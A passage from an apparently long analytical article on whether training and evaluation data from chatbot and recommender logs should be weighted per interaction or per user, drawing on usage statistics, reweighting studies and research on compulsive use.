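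The 2025 paper also includes education and job data for a sample of about 130,000 users, which may not be representative. Work accounted for 37% of messages from people without a bachelor's degree, 46% from those with one, and 48% from those with some graduate education. These figures imply that the messages in a log would change if the educational mix of users did, though they don't show how over-represented graduates are. Adjusting for job, age and other characteristics cut the differences between education groups roughly in half.

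A user's plan is a rough sign of what they can afford. Mikolaj reports that in September 2026, 24.7% of messages on the free plan were about work, compared with 42.4% on Go (the cheapest paid plan), 50.8% on Plus and 68.1% on Pro. A company that trained only on its paying customers' conversations would therefore have a much larger share of work messages in its data than one that trained on everyone's. Wealth may not be the cause of the difference, since people who need a chatbot for their job have more reason to pay for one.

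### Different products, different users

How a product's users differ from the public depends partly on what the product does well, what it costs and where people come across it. OPPO's assistant Xiaobu collects clicks only from people with an OPPO phone, and WildChat contains conversations only from people who agreed to share them.

The contrast between ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude is more informative because both are general-purpose products. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about computer programming, while an earlier Anthropic study found that 33% of work-related Claude conversations were. The two percentages have different denominators, since the first covers all messages and the second covers only work-related conversations.

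Technical help, which includes programming, mathematics and data analysis, made up just over 10% of ChatGPT's work-related messages in July 2025. Programming alone can't have been more than that, so its share was at most about a third of its share on Claude.

Chatterji and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the types of people who use each product, and their job data make this plausible. Technical help made up 37% of work messages from ChatGPT users in computer-related jobs, 16% from those in engineering and science, and only about 8% from those in other occupations. Claude's log therefore looked roughly as ChatGPT's might if most ChatGPT users had computer-related jobs. This comparison is only suggestive, because one study counted messages and the other conversations, and people with the same job may choose different chatbots for different tasks.

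In two thirds of the countries that Daepp and Slaughter studied, schoolwork was the main purpose for the largest group of Copilot users, while requests for tutoring or teaching made up about 10% of ChatGPT messages. Part of this gap comes from definitions, since a student who asks for an essay is doing schoolwork but isn't asking for tutoring. Part comes from the Copilot sample, in which a small country could supply as many users as India.

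Figures for "AI users" in general are therefore a poor substitute for figures on one product's users, because they mostly describe users of the largest product. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 1 billion monthly users and Claude had 56 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bulgarian news report *Най-бързо в историята*. If those groups didn't overlap, Claude's users would be about 5% of the combined total. A log of Claude conversations could be a fair sample of Claude's users even if it matched the combined group badly.

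### From users to training data

Some people use a product without supplying any training data. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* confirms that users can opt out of having their content used for training. Opting out takes some knowledge and effort, and usually some concern about privacy, so users who opt out may well differ from those who don't. If 10% of users opt out, and their average support for a chatbot that remembers personal details is 20 points lower than other users', then average support among the remaining users is two points higher than among all users.

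Signals leaves out the same people, as OpenAI (2026) explains in its report on the programme. In this respect its statistics match the pool of conversations available for training better than they match the full user base. But OpenAI designed the other exclusions for a research sample, and they needn't apply to training:

- Signals covers only accounts with a declared age of at least 18. If conversations from minors or from people who gave no age remain in the training data, that data may be younger than Signals suggests.
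- According to the documentation that Rijo quotes, Signals also leaves out deleted accounts, enterprise messages and Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably understates business use.
- Chatterji and colleagues left out people who weren't logged in, a minority of users, along with banned accounts and deleted conversations.

Business accounts may matter most, because many people do their paid work on them. If a company excludes those accounts from its training data, its models will learn about office work mainly from people who do it on personal accounts, such as freelancers and employees whose firms have no subscription. Those people may want different things from a model than the staff of a large company do.

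The user base officially excludes residents of some countries. OpenAI lists Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as places where it doesn't operate. About a fifth of the world's people live in these seven countries, most of them in China. Some residents may get access through a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be elsewhere. Signals infers location from network addresses, so it would usually assign those people to the wrong country.

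Some of these skews are easier for a company to check than others. OpenAI's *Privacy policy* says that the company records users' country and time zone and notes when they submit feedback on a response. OpenAI can therefore compare the countries in its feedback log with the world's population. It has to guess gender from names, and it would need a source outside the log for income.

Sampling can change the results even when the population stays the same. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* notes that Signals and the 2025 paper use the same instructions to sort messages by topic but report different shares of requests seeking information. For mid-2025, the paper gives 24% and Signals 18.3%. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference.

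One possible cause is the unit of sampling. Chatterji and colleagues drew conversations at random and took one message from each, which gives a short conversation the same weight as a long one. If Signals draws messages directly, long conversations count for more. People who look up a single fact tend to have short conversations, so they would count for more in the paper than in Signals. Each new edition of Signals also revises earlier months, so a small change between editions may reflect a new method rather than new users.

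## The case for counting every interaction

Per-event weighting, which gives a user with n events a weight of n, is the default when a developer does not reweight the data. There are also three arguments for choosing it deliberately, each of which depends on an assumption that can fail.

### Stake, precision and the average experience

Someone who opens a chatbot fifty times a week is more affected by its behaviour than someone who opens it twice. Suppose an update adds a pointless closing line to every answer, and reading it is equally annoying each time. The first person experiences 25 times as much annoyance as the second, and per-event weighting gives them 25 times the influence. Weighting the two people equally would ignore this difference.

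Counting every interaction works if about the same amount is at stake in each one. A person who asks a single question about a lump on their neck may have more at stake than one who asks for fifty limericks. People may also be light users because the product serves them badly, in which case their number of interactions measures how well it suits them now, not how much they would gain from a better one.

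Heavy users' preferences can also be estimated more precisely. Suppose we estimate a user's preference for long answers from the share of their events in which they preferred one, and that a single choice varies around the user's true preference with a variance of 0.2. With two events, the standard error of that share is about 32 percentage points, so we learn almost nothing about the user. With 50 independent events, it is about six points. If all users had the same true preference, the most precise estimate of it would weight each user by their number of events, which is per-event weighting. Weighting users equally would be less precise.

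If users differ, the best weight grows more slowly than n:

best weight for a user ∝ 1 / (variance of true preferences between users + variance of a single choice / n)

If true preferences have a standard deviation of 20 points, a user with 50 events should get about three times the weight of a user with two, not 25 times. The formula also assumes that preference is unrelated to use. If the two are related, the covariance gap returns, and extra precision only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The precision argument therefore justifies giving heavy users some extra weight, but it justifies full per-event weighting only where users' preferences hardly differ.

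The argument from the average experience doesn't assume anything about what users deserve. In the hypothetical chatbot with ten heavy and ninety light users, people preferred a long answer in 472 of the 680 interactions and a short one in the other 208. The average user leans towards short answers, but making them the default would give people the answer they like less 69% of the time. Anyone who wants to count users equally has to explain why this outcome is better.

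The weak point of this argument is that the mix of users can change. If all ninety light users left because they disliked long answers, the share of interactions in which people got the answer they preferred would rise from 69.4% to 80%, although nobody's experience had improved. The number of such interactions would fall from 472 to 400. A company that follows this argument should therefore track the number as well as the share.

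### Whose data improve recommendations

Data from heavy users can also improve a system for other people. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, Weis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three public datasets: location check-ins from Gowalla, business reviews from Yelp2018 and book reviews from Amazon-Book. Each distinct pair of user and item counts as one event, so a second visit to the same café is not counted.

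One analysis split users into heavy and light at the median number of events. It also split them by the average popularity of their items, where an item's popularity is the number of people who interacted with it, and called users below the median "niche" and the rest "mainstream". Each of the four resulting groups contains roughly a quarter of the users, but their shares of the events are very unequal.

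| Share of events | Gowalla | Yelp2018 | Amazon-Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, niche | 38.7% | 38.5% | 44.5% |
| Heavy, mainstream | 40.8% | 36.2% | 33.3% |
| Light, niche | 11.0% | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Light, mainstream | 9.6% | 12.8% | 11.7% |

The heavy niche group, which the paper calls "power-niche users", is larger than chance would produce. Liu and colleagues randomly swapped items between users while keeping every user's activity and every item's popularity fixed. In all three datasets, the real group was more than two standard deviations larger than its average size in the shuffled versions. This doesn't mean that heavy users generally have niche tastes, since slightly more of them are mainstream on Gowalla.

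To measure how useful each group's data is, the team trained LightGCN on a random fifth of users. LightGCN is a neural recommender that passes information along the links between users and items. They then retrained it with extra users from one group added, and checked how well each version predicted events held back from the original fifth. They measured this by recall, the share of a person's held-back items that appear near the top of that person's recommendations.

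Adding heavy niche users raised overall recall more than adding any other group in all three datasets (Gowalla, Yelp2018 and Amazon-Book), although on Yelp2018 adding users of any kind barely improved it. Adding heavy niche users also raised recall for niche users by up to 10%. This was the largest gain from any added group on Gowalla and Yelp2018, and the second largest on Amazon-Book. Adding light mainstream users often helped least.

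The comparison matched groups by number of users, not number of events. A heavy niche user contributes three to four times as many events as a light niche user, so much of the difference between them may be due to volume. That is consistent with the argument for per-event weighting, which rests on volume. Heavy mainstream users are a fairer comparison for the effect of taste, because each contributes nearly as many events as a heavy niche user. They still helped less than heavy niche users did.

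### The PAIR weights

Liu and colleagues then built a weighting method called PAIR (Popularity-and-Activity-Informed Reweighting). It modifies the Bayesian Personalized Ranking loss, which takes an item i that the user interacted with and an item j that they did not, and penalizes the model unless it scores i well above j. The original loss sums over all such pairs, which makes a user's weight almost exactly proportional to n. PAIR replaces it with

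loss = − sum over users of n^α × average over pairs (i, j) of [ p^(−β) × ln σ(score of i − score of j) ]

where p is the popularity of item i, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The parameter α sets the influence of heavy users. At α = 0 every user has the same weight before any adjustment for items, which is per-user normalization, and at α = 1 every event does. At α = 0.5, a user with 50 events has five times the weight of a user with two. The parameter β reduces the weight of popular items, on the reasoning that people may choose them only because they see them more often. With β = 0.5, an item with 10,000 users counts a tenth as much as one with 100.

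The team tried five values of α and four of β, and kept the pair with the best recall on separate validation data. The table shows recall in the top 20 recommendations for LightGCN and for matrix factorization, a simpler model that represents each user and item as a list of numbers.

| Model and dataset | Equal users (α = 0, β = 0) | Equal events (α = 1, β = 0) | PAIR | Chosen α, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
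| Matrix factorization, Gowalla | 9.76% | 9.10% | 12.03% | 0, 0.5 |
| Matrix factorization, Yelp2018 | 2.76% | 2.77% | 3.44% | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Matrix factorization, Amazon-Book | 0.39% | 0.44% | 0.43% | 0.75, 0 |
| LightGCN, Gowalla | 18.05% | 17.66% | 17.97% | 0.5, 0 |
| LightGCN, Yelp2018 | 6.20% | 6.29% | 6.41% | 1, 0.25 |
| LightGCN, Amazon-Book | 3.49% | 3.51% | 3.52% | 0.25, 0.25 |

Compared with weighting users equally, PAIR raised recall by an average of 20.1% for matrix factorization and 1.2% for LightGCN. For matrix factorization, it also raised niche users' recall by 23.0% and the share of items the system ever recommends by 9.4%. In five of the six cases, it improved recall while reducing the tendency to rank popular items higher.

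Most of the large gains come from β, however, and so have little to do with heavy users. With matrix factorization on Gowalla, the best α was 0. On Yelp2018, a version with α fixed at 0 and only β tuned reached 3.50%, at least as good as PAIR. The two columns with β = 0 isolate the choice between users and events, and they disagree. Equal users did better on Gowalla with both models, while equal events did better or about as well on the other two datasets. The chosen α lies strictly between 0 and 1 in four of the six cases. (The paper's text counts five, but its own table lists four.)

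The recall metric here is an average over users, so each user counts equally in the test. Yet in some cases the model scored higher on that test when heavy users had more weight in training. A developer who wants to serve all users equally may therefore have a technical reason to train with unequal weights.

That reason concerns accuracy, which doesn't determine whose wishes a system should serve. Location data from taxis may be the best source for predicting a city's travel times, but that doesn't mean taxi drivers should decide where the roads go. Similarly, someone who has reviewed 300 books helps a model learn which books attract the same readers, whether or not the system should promote that person's taste. The datasets record only that a review exists, so they don't distinguish a scathing review from an enthusiastic one.

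Recommenders also represent each user separately, so they can learn from a heavy user without giving everyone else that user's recommendations. A chatbot with one default personality doesn't have this separation, so training on a heavy user's data can change how it responds to everyone.

### Whether people benefit from everything they use

The stake argument treats use as a sign of benefit. Economists often reason this way, assuming that people know what is good for them and that their choices therefore reveal what they value. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested that assumption experimentally for social media.

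In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time, and the study followed their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Independently of that offer, they let a random group set daily time limits that would block an app once its limit was reached.

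The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Use today therefore raises use later, which economists call habit formation.

The time limits test self-control, because someone who uses an app exactly as much as they want has no reason to restrict themselves. Participants received no payment for setting a limit, yet 78% of those with the option set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Use in the group offered the option fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

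Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results. It predicts that without self-control problems people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31%. This is more than double the measured effect of the limits because app use is habit-forming, so extra use today leads to more tomorrow. The 31% depends on the model's assumptions, including a linear relation between price and use.

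*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. That 13% must account for at least a quarter of all the added minutes.

A log weighted by use would count all those minutes as evidence of what people want. But overuse distorts relative weights only if it makes up a larger fraction of heavy users' time than of light users' time. If everyone spent 31% more time than they wished, a person who used the apps for five hours a day would still have five times the weight of a person who used them for one, the same ratio as without overuse. Excess minutes alone don't show whether the fraction is larger for heavy users, because a person can waste 100 minutes a day only if they use the apps for at least that long.

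Overuse also doesn't mean that people would be better off without the product. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the annual benefit to users from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. A habit can also come from learning to get more out of a product. The evidence is therefore strongest against giving the last hour of a day's use the same weight as the first.

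The sample was self-selected, and the first months of the pandemic had raised screen time. The surveys guided participants through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. When the researchers reweighted participants to resemble the American public more closely, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew. Short-form video has spread since 2020, and the brief gives no new measurements of its effect.

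### Heavy chatbot use and wellbeing

The best-known evidence on chatbots comes from a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, or longer if they liked. The team randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic.

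In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted participants into ten groups by total time spent using a chatbot. By the end of the study, those in the heaviest groups socialized less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and reported more problematic use, and these changes were statistically significant. The researchers detected no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic conditions on these outcomes or on loneliness. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes whatever their condition.

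But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the trial can't show that heavy use caused harm, as the MIT Media Lab acknowledges. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the average fall in loneliness over the four weeks might have happened anyway. More than 60% of recruits did not complete the study, and they may have differed from those who did.

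The correlation between heavy use and loneliness is consistent with causation in either direction, and the direction matters for weighting. If heavy use makes people lonelier, giving heavy users extra weight rewards whatever keeps them talking. If loneliness leads to heavy use, those people may need the chatbot more than others do, which strengthens the stake argument.

### Telling work from compulsion in a log

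Defenders of per-event weighting can reply that much heavy use is plainly work, not scrolling that people do against their better judgement. For example, a programmer might leave several Codex agents running overnight.

Evidence from ChatGPT's logs partly supports them. Phang and colleagues followed people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of its Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. They used automated classifiers to detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. Heavy users triggered all the classifiers more often than randomly chosen voice users did, and triggered some of them more than twice as often. But among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, most rarely triggered a typical classifier. Each cue appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users for that cue, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

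High use therefore doesn't reliably indicate emotional use, even in a voice product, where one would expect emotional use to be common. The study can't show how much of the remaining use was work, since a conversation without emotional cues could also be a quiz or idle chat.

Classifying the content of conversations is still the easiest way to start separating the two kinds of use. Among around 400 people who had also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often, so the labels do measure something real. However, the classifiers are biased toward flagging long conversations. In the trial, one matching message was enough to mark a whole conversation, so longer ones had more chances of a match. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this.

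Even a perfect topic label would separate work from leisure, not beneficial use from compulsive use. People can check a work tool compulsively, and a long evening conversation may be exactly what someone wanted. At work, a programmer may also send ten messages because the first nine answers were wrong, and per-event weighting then counts the product's failures as evidence of a greater stake.

The social media experiment suggests better signals of benefit. A product could let people set their own time limits and log when they set, reach or remove one. It could also ask a random sample of users how much they would ideally use it and compare their answers with their actual use. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, about 42% of participants wanted no change in their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. Repeated use by the first group is much better evidence of benefit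 than repeated use by the second. For work, the product could log whether the user kept the code or document the chatbot produced.

With such data, a defender of per-event weighting could count use only up to the limit a person had set. Someone who set a limit of one hour and stayed for two would get the weight of one hour. This would still miss people who don't notice their own overuse. Participants in the experiment's control group underestimated their future use by about 4% on average, even after being reminded of their past use.

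## The case for counting every user equally

Per-user normalization gives everyone in the log the same total weight, so a person who opens a chatbot fifty times a week has no more influence on what it learns than one who opens it twice. The moral argument is that using a shared system more doesn't entitle someone to more say in how it behaves. How often people use a chatbot depends on their jobs, their free time and whether they can pay for a subscription, and none of these makes their views more important.

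Counting users equally also has a practical advantage, because n, the number of events per user, depends on how engineers define an event. If they log each step a coding agent takes instead of each instruction it receives, per-event weighting can multiply a programmer's influence several hundredfold. Per-user normalization keeps the programmer's total weight the same, although the definition still affects which parts of their use count most within that total.

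*Mitigating Mainstream Bias in Recommendation* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2023) treats poor recommendations for people with uncommon tastes or less activity as a fairness problem. The problem could reinforce itself, as with languages that have few users, because badly served light users have less reason to come back and so supply even less data.

Counting every user equally looks less attractive when most users hardly know the product. In WildChat, nearly 95% of users have only one conversation, and together they supply about 53% of all conversations. Per-user normalization would raise their share of the weight to nearly 95%, so the result would mostly describe first encounters. People who tried a chatbot once have preferences, but they can't tell us much about how it should behave in a hundredth conversation.

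### Equal weights and equal samples

*Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) gives the general form of a training loss with one weight per user:

total loss = sum over users of (user's weight) × (user's loss)

Per-user normalization gives every user a weight of 1 if their loss is the average over their events, or 1/n if it is the total over their n events. The latter is the same as multiplying the loss on each event by 1/n. The weights can also be chosen to favour any group of users. The thesis uses them to favour people with unusual tastes, and suggests that a company might also give very inactive users a high weight to keep them from leaving.

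In the invented example of a chatbot with a hundred users, each of a heavy user's fifty events gets a weight of 1/50, and each of a light user's two events gets a weight of 1/2. These weights produce the user average of 44%.

For a simple statistic, an analyst can get the same result by averaging within each user first and then across users. Microsoft does something similar in A/B tests with "double average" metrics such as revenue per user per active day, described in *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (Mahmoudzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The analyst divides each user's total by the number of days they were active, then averages across users. A user active on 14 days therefore counts once, not 14 times. A user who does more on each active day still raises the metric, because the first step divides by days and not by events.

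The period over which n is counted matters too. Suppose a company retrains its model every day and normalizes users within each day's data. Users then count equally within each day, but over a month they are weighted by the number of days they were active, so a person who comes daily gets thirty times the weight of a person who comes once.

YouTube provides the best-known example of equal weighting in a large product. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system in which one neural network selects candidate videos and another ranks them. The team trained the first network on a fixed number of examples per user, so that a small group of very active viewers would not dominate the loss. The paper reports that this improved live metrics (measurements on real users) but gives no figures, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was or whether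 light users benefited.

Taking a fixed number of events from each user also requires a way to handle people who have fewer. In *Covington 2016*, a set of reading notes on the paper, charleslow was unsure how the rule works in practice. One option is to sample with replacement, as Liu and colleagues do in PAIR, a weighting method that can also give active users more weight. If the hundred-user chatbot trains on about 680 examples per pass through the data, each user supplies about seven. A light user's two events then appear three or four times each, while most of a heavy user's fifty are left for later passes.

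Equal weights don't remove every advantage of heavy use. Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a list of numbers, called a vector, and adjust both slightly with every event. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions* (2022) points out that an active user accumulates more of these adjustments and tends to end up with a longer vector, which then pushes item vectors further. Its method rescales every user's vector to length one during training, without changing the event weights.

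### Sampling accounts instead of events

Researchers who can't get a whole log can correct for activity when they choose whom to study. Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026), in *Friends as Sensors*, wanted a random sample of people on X, formerly Twitter, but had access to a random 1% of posts, in which frequent posters are more likely to appear. Over two weeks, the sample of posts contained 17.3 million English-language posts from 6.9 million accounts. The team kept the 4.3 million accounts that met minimum standards for age, activity and followers, and drew 10,000 of them with probabilities inversely proportional to how often they posted.

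The correction is approximate. An account with m posts in the two weeks appears in a 1% stream with probability 1 − 0.99^m, which rises almost in proportion to m at first but can never exceed 1. Dividing by m therefore under-represents the busiest accounts. After the division, an account with 1,000 posts has only about a tenth of the chance of an account with ten.

Accounts chosen evenly can still differ widely in how much they have posted. The 9,741 accounts whose posts Angermaier and colleagues could retrieve had produced about 27 million posts, with a mean of 2,812 per account, a median of 716 and a Gini coefficient of 0.746. To compare the quality of the news that different groups shared, they therefore averaged the quality scores of each author's links before comparing authors.

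### Caps and softer weights

A cap limits how many events a user can contribute. With a cap of c, a user's total weight is n or c, whichever is smaller. If c is 5 in the hundred-user chatbot, heavy users have a total weight of 5 each and light users keep their 2, so the estimate is

(10 × 5 × 80% + 90 × 2 × 40%) / (10 × 5 + 90 × 2) = 48.7%

A cap of 2 would give full normalization, since no user has fewer than two events.

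Another option is to weight each event by n^(−a), which gives the user a total weight of n^(1−a), the same as PAIR's n^α with α = 1 − a. At a = 0.5, a user's total weight is the square root of n, and the estimate is 54.3%. A cap of 10 gives the same estimate because both methods give a heavy user five times the weight of a light one. The two methods differ in logs with a wider range of users. A user with 10,000 events has about 32 times the weight of a user with 10 under the square root, but the same weight under the cap.

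| Method | Heavy user's weight relative to a light user's | Estimated preference for long answers | Effective number of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-event weighting | 25 | 69.4% | 680 |
| Square root | 5 | 54.3% | 392 |
| Cap of 5 events | 2.5 | 48.7% | 286 |
| Per-user normalization | 1 | 44.0% | 221 |

Online retailers use caps for a different reason, which is that a few big spenders landing in one group of an A/B test can outweigh the effect of a new feature. In *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, Wang and Burke (2019) examined two weeks of spending in a sample of ten million eBay customers, which they caution is not representative of the company's sales. Among those who bought something, the top 1% spent at least $1,250 each and accounted for 28% of the total. Even with two million customers in each group, a test could reliably detect only changes of about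 7.5% or more in average spending, and most new features have smaller effects.

Replacing every amount above a threshold with the threshold itself greatly reduced this noise, but setting the threshold separately for each group produced too many false positives. In 500 simulated tests with no real difference between the groups, about 50 should have been significant at the 10% level. When Wang and Burke set separate thresholds, 79 were, compared with 46 under a common threshold. They also object that a cap gives the same weight to a customer who spends around a thousand dollars and one who spends over a million. They prefer Huber regression, which treats small deviations as ordinary regression does but makes the penalty for large ones grow more slowly.

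eBay wants to know average spending with the big spenders included, and the cap distorts that figure. Wang and Burke found that the best cap rises as the sample grows, because noise matters less relative to this distortion. For someone who thinks users should count equally, the cap brings the estimate closer to the right figure, so a larger log is a reason to lower the cap.

Comparisons on public datasets slightly favour the middle ground. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple yet Effective Negative Sampling Plugin for Constructing Positive Sample Pairs*, built a training method for recommenders that includes an event weight of

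1 / log(b × n + 1)

where n is the number of items linked to the user, including some that the method adds itself, and b is a setting. When b is tiny, log(b × n + 1) is close to b × n, so the weight is proportional to 1/n and all users have nearly the same total. As b grows, the weights flatten out towards per-event weighting. The team tried values from 0.001 to 0.5. In the hundred-user chatbot, these would give a heavy user between 1.02 and 5.3 times a light user's total weight. Accuracy was highest at intermediate values.

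Wu and colleagues think that steep weights do badly because a few inactive users dominate training. That can't be quite right if all users have nearly the same total weight. A more likely cause is that single events from inactive users get very large weights, and single events are noisy.

They also compared their formula with three others: the inverse square root, a weight that decays exponentially with activity, and a capped version of 1/n. On film ratings from MovieLens, recall in the top 20 recommendations was 38.40% without user weights and between 39.22% and 39.56% with them. On product ratings from Epinions, it was 12.62% without and between 12.66% and 13.01% with them. The choice of formula hardly mattered, and the Epinions gains are about the size of the variation between random seeds. Most of the method's improvement over standard training comes from other components.

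The weights raised recall for the 1,000 least active users in each dataset, from 48.6% to 50.6% on Pinterest, from 42.2% to 43.0% on MovieLens and from 12.0% to 12.6% on Epinions. Recall for everyone else also rose, by 0.2 to 1 point. Reducing heavy users' influence on a recommender therefore doesn't necessarily make it worse for them, perhaps because they have enough events for it to learn their tastes even at a lower weight.

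### The cost in precision

Per-user normalization puts a lot of weight on people about whom the log contains little evidence. Each of a light user's two events counts 25 times as much as a heavy user's event. The formula for effective sample size, applied to the weights of single events, shows the cost:

(500 × 1/50 + 180 × 1/2)² / (500 × (1/50)² + 180 × (1/2)²) = 100² / (0.2 + 45) = 221

The 680 events are now only as informative as 221 equally weighted ones. Light users contribute 45 of the 45.2 in the denominator, so nearly all the noise comes from them. If a single choice has a variance of 0.2, the standard error rises from 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points.

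For anyone who wants the user average, this loss of precision is small compared with the 25.4-point error that equal weighting removes. Per-event weighting would give the better estimate only if its bias were less than about 2.5 points, because its squared bias would then be smaller than the variance that equal weighting adds. With a million users in the same proportions, that threshold falls to 0.025 points. A large company therefore has little reason to accept the bias when it estimates a single average. It has more reason when it trains a model with many settings or looks at small groups, because each estimate then uses fewer events.

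The figure of 221 applies if the hundred users are the whole population of interest. If they are a sample from a larger user base, the estimate also depends on which users were sampled, and per-event weighting gives ten people a large share of the weight. Suppose true preferences have a standard deviation of 20 points within each group, heavy and light. The standard error is then 5.0 points with per-event weighting and 3.6 with normalization, so counting users equally makes the estimate more precise here. The cap and the square root give slightly lower standard errors, 3.4 and 3.5 points.

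### OPPO's activity weight

OPPO tested a much milder correction on live users of Xiaobu, the phone assistant that suggests queries. Shi and colleagues sorted users into groups by how often they had used the assistant, and gave each training record the weight

σ(average click rate of all users − click rate of the user's activity group) + 0.5

where σ is the logistic function and the click rates are in percentage units. Suppose the overall click rate is 1%, a busy group's is 2% and a quiet group's is 0.5%. Records from the busy group get a weight of σ(−1) + 0.5, or 0.77, and those from the quiet group get 1.12.

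OPPO randomly assigned users to a model trained with this weight or to one trained without it. The paper reports the following click rates.

| Users | Without the weight | With the weight | Reported relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past click rate below average | 0.78% | 0.85% | 9.0% |
| Past click rate above average | 2.01% | 2.03% | 1.0% |
| All | 1.06% | 1.12% | 5.7% |

The reported rises come from rounded click rates. The paper also gives the counts of clicks and displayed suggestions, which imply rises of 8.0%, 1.0% and 5.1%. It has no confidence intervals, but the rise among people with high past click rates is small enough to be due to chance. The improvement among the others looks real.

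It is weak evidence for counting users equally, because the formula does not come close to weighting them equally. The weight depends on a group's click rate and not on n, so a very active group that rarely clicked would gain weight. The formula also keeps every weight between 0.5 and 1.5, so a user with 100 records still outweighs a user with one by at least 100 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 33 to 1. In the final version of the system, Shi and colleagues take the square root of the product of the activity weight and a weight based on ranking scores. If the two users have the same ranking weight, the minimum ratio rises to 58 to 1.

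The test measured clicks, not whether the suggestions represent what users want. More clicks from people who seldom click may mean that the suggestions suit them better, or only that the suggestions are more tempting. The click rate is an average over displayed suggestions, so people who see more suggestions count for more. People with low past click rates saw 77% of the suggestions, and a model could raise the overall rate most easily by improving the suggestions shown to them.

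### Light users who never appear

Normalization can equalize only the users who appear in the log. Wang and colleagues imagine a website where half of the users are heavy users who visit every day, and the other half visit about every second day. Heavy users make up two thirds of the people in a one-day log from this site, so weighting everyone in the log equally still gives them two thirds of the influence.

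For this website, a slightly longer log solves the problem. Heavy users make up 57% of the people seen over two days and 50.2% of those seen over a week. Real products also have users who come once a month or once a year, and those users make the bias last. Suppose people's daily visit probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share who never appear in k days is the average of (1 − p)^k over all values of p, which is

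1 / (k + 1)

After 14 days, one user in 15 is still missing from the log, and after 28 days, one in 29 is. If the missing users' average preference differs from the logged users' average by 30 points, the 14-day average is off by 2 points even with perfect normalization.

Wang and colleagues work this out for A/B tests that measure the effect of a new feature per user per day. The test adds up the effects on everyone who appeared and divides by the number of people who appeared. Those who never came add nothing to the total but belong in the denominator, so the result is too large. For k days the bias is approximately

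true effect × f(0) / k

where f(0) is the density of users whose visit probability is close to zero. The bias is thus proportional to 1/k, unless a product has almost no extremely light users. The team, most of whom worked at Microsoft, write that in their experience many websites have a significant proportion of them.

Because the bias shrinks in a known way, an analyst can estimate it from the log and subtract it. Write h(k) for the result after k days and assume that h(k) = truth + b/k, where b is unknown. Multiplying by k gives k × truth + b, and doing the same for k − 1 days gives (k − 1) × truth + b. The unknown b cancels in the difference:

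truth = k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1)

Using only the first k − 1 days for the second term would make the estimate noisy. Wang and colleagues therefore use the jackknife. They leave out each day in turn, compute the result from the remaining days, and use the average.

The team simulated 14-day tests with 1,000 users in each group, evenly spread visit probabilities and a true effect of 1/3. The uncorrected estimate was too high by 0.022 on average, or 6.6% of the true effect. After the correction, the average error was −0.002, indistinguishable from zero. In a second simulation, the new feature had a larger effect on people who had used it on few days, as might happen when novelty wears off. This violates the method's assumptions, and the correction reduced the bias only from 0.037 to 0.013.

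The method also assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people visit, which is doubtful if an update makes a chatbot more annoying. And because the method only corrects an average, it doesn't help with training a model, which would require the missing users' actual conversations.

Analysts face a related choice about how long to observe each person. Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues compare two ways to analyse a 14-day test. The "open" method uses all the data from everyone who appeared. The "bounded" method follows each person for seven days from their first visit and drops anyone who arrived too late to be followed that long. Light users are more likely to arrive late, so the bounded method loses more of them, even though it observes everyone it keeps for the same length of time. Its variance is also more than 50% larger than the open method's in the paper's model of an online service.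 The team mostly uses the open method.

### When one person is several users

Normalization depends on knowing which user produced each event, which per-event weighting doesn't require. Suppose each of the ten heavy users in the invented chatbot spreads their fifty events evenly over five accounts. The log now appears to have 140 users, and the normalized estimate rises from 44% to 54.3% because each heavy user counts five times. With a cap of 5 events per account, the estimate rises from 48.7% to 63.3%. The per-event average stays at 69.4%.

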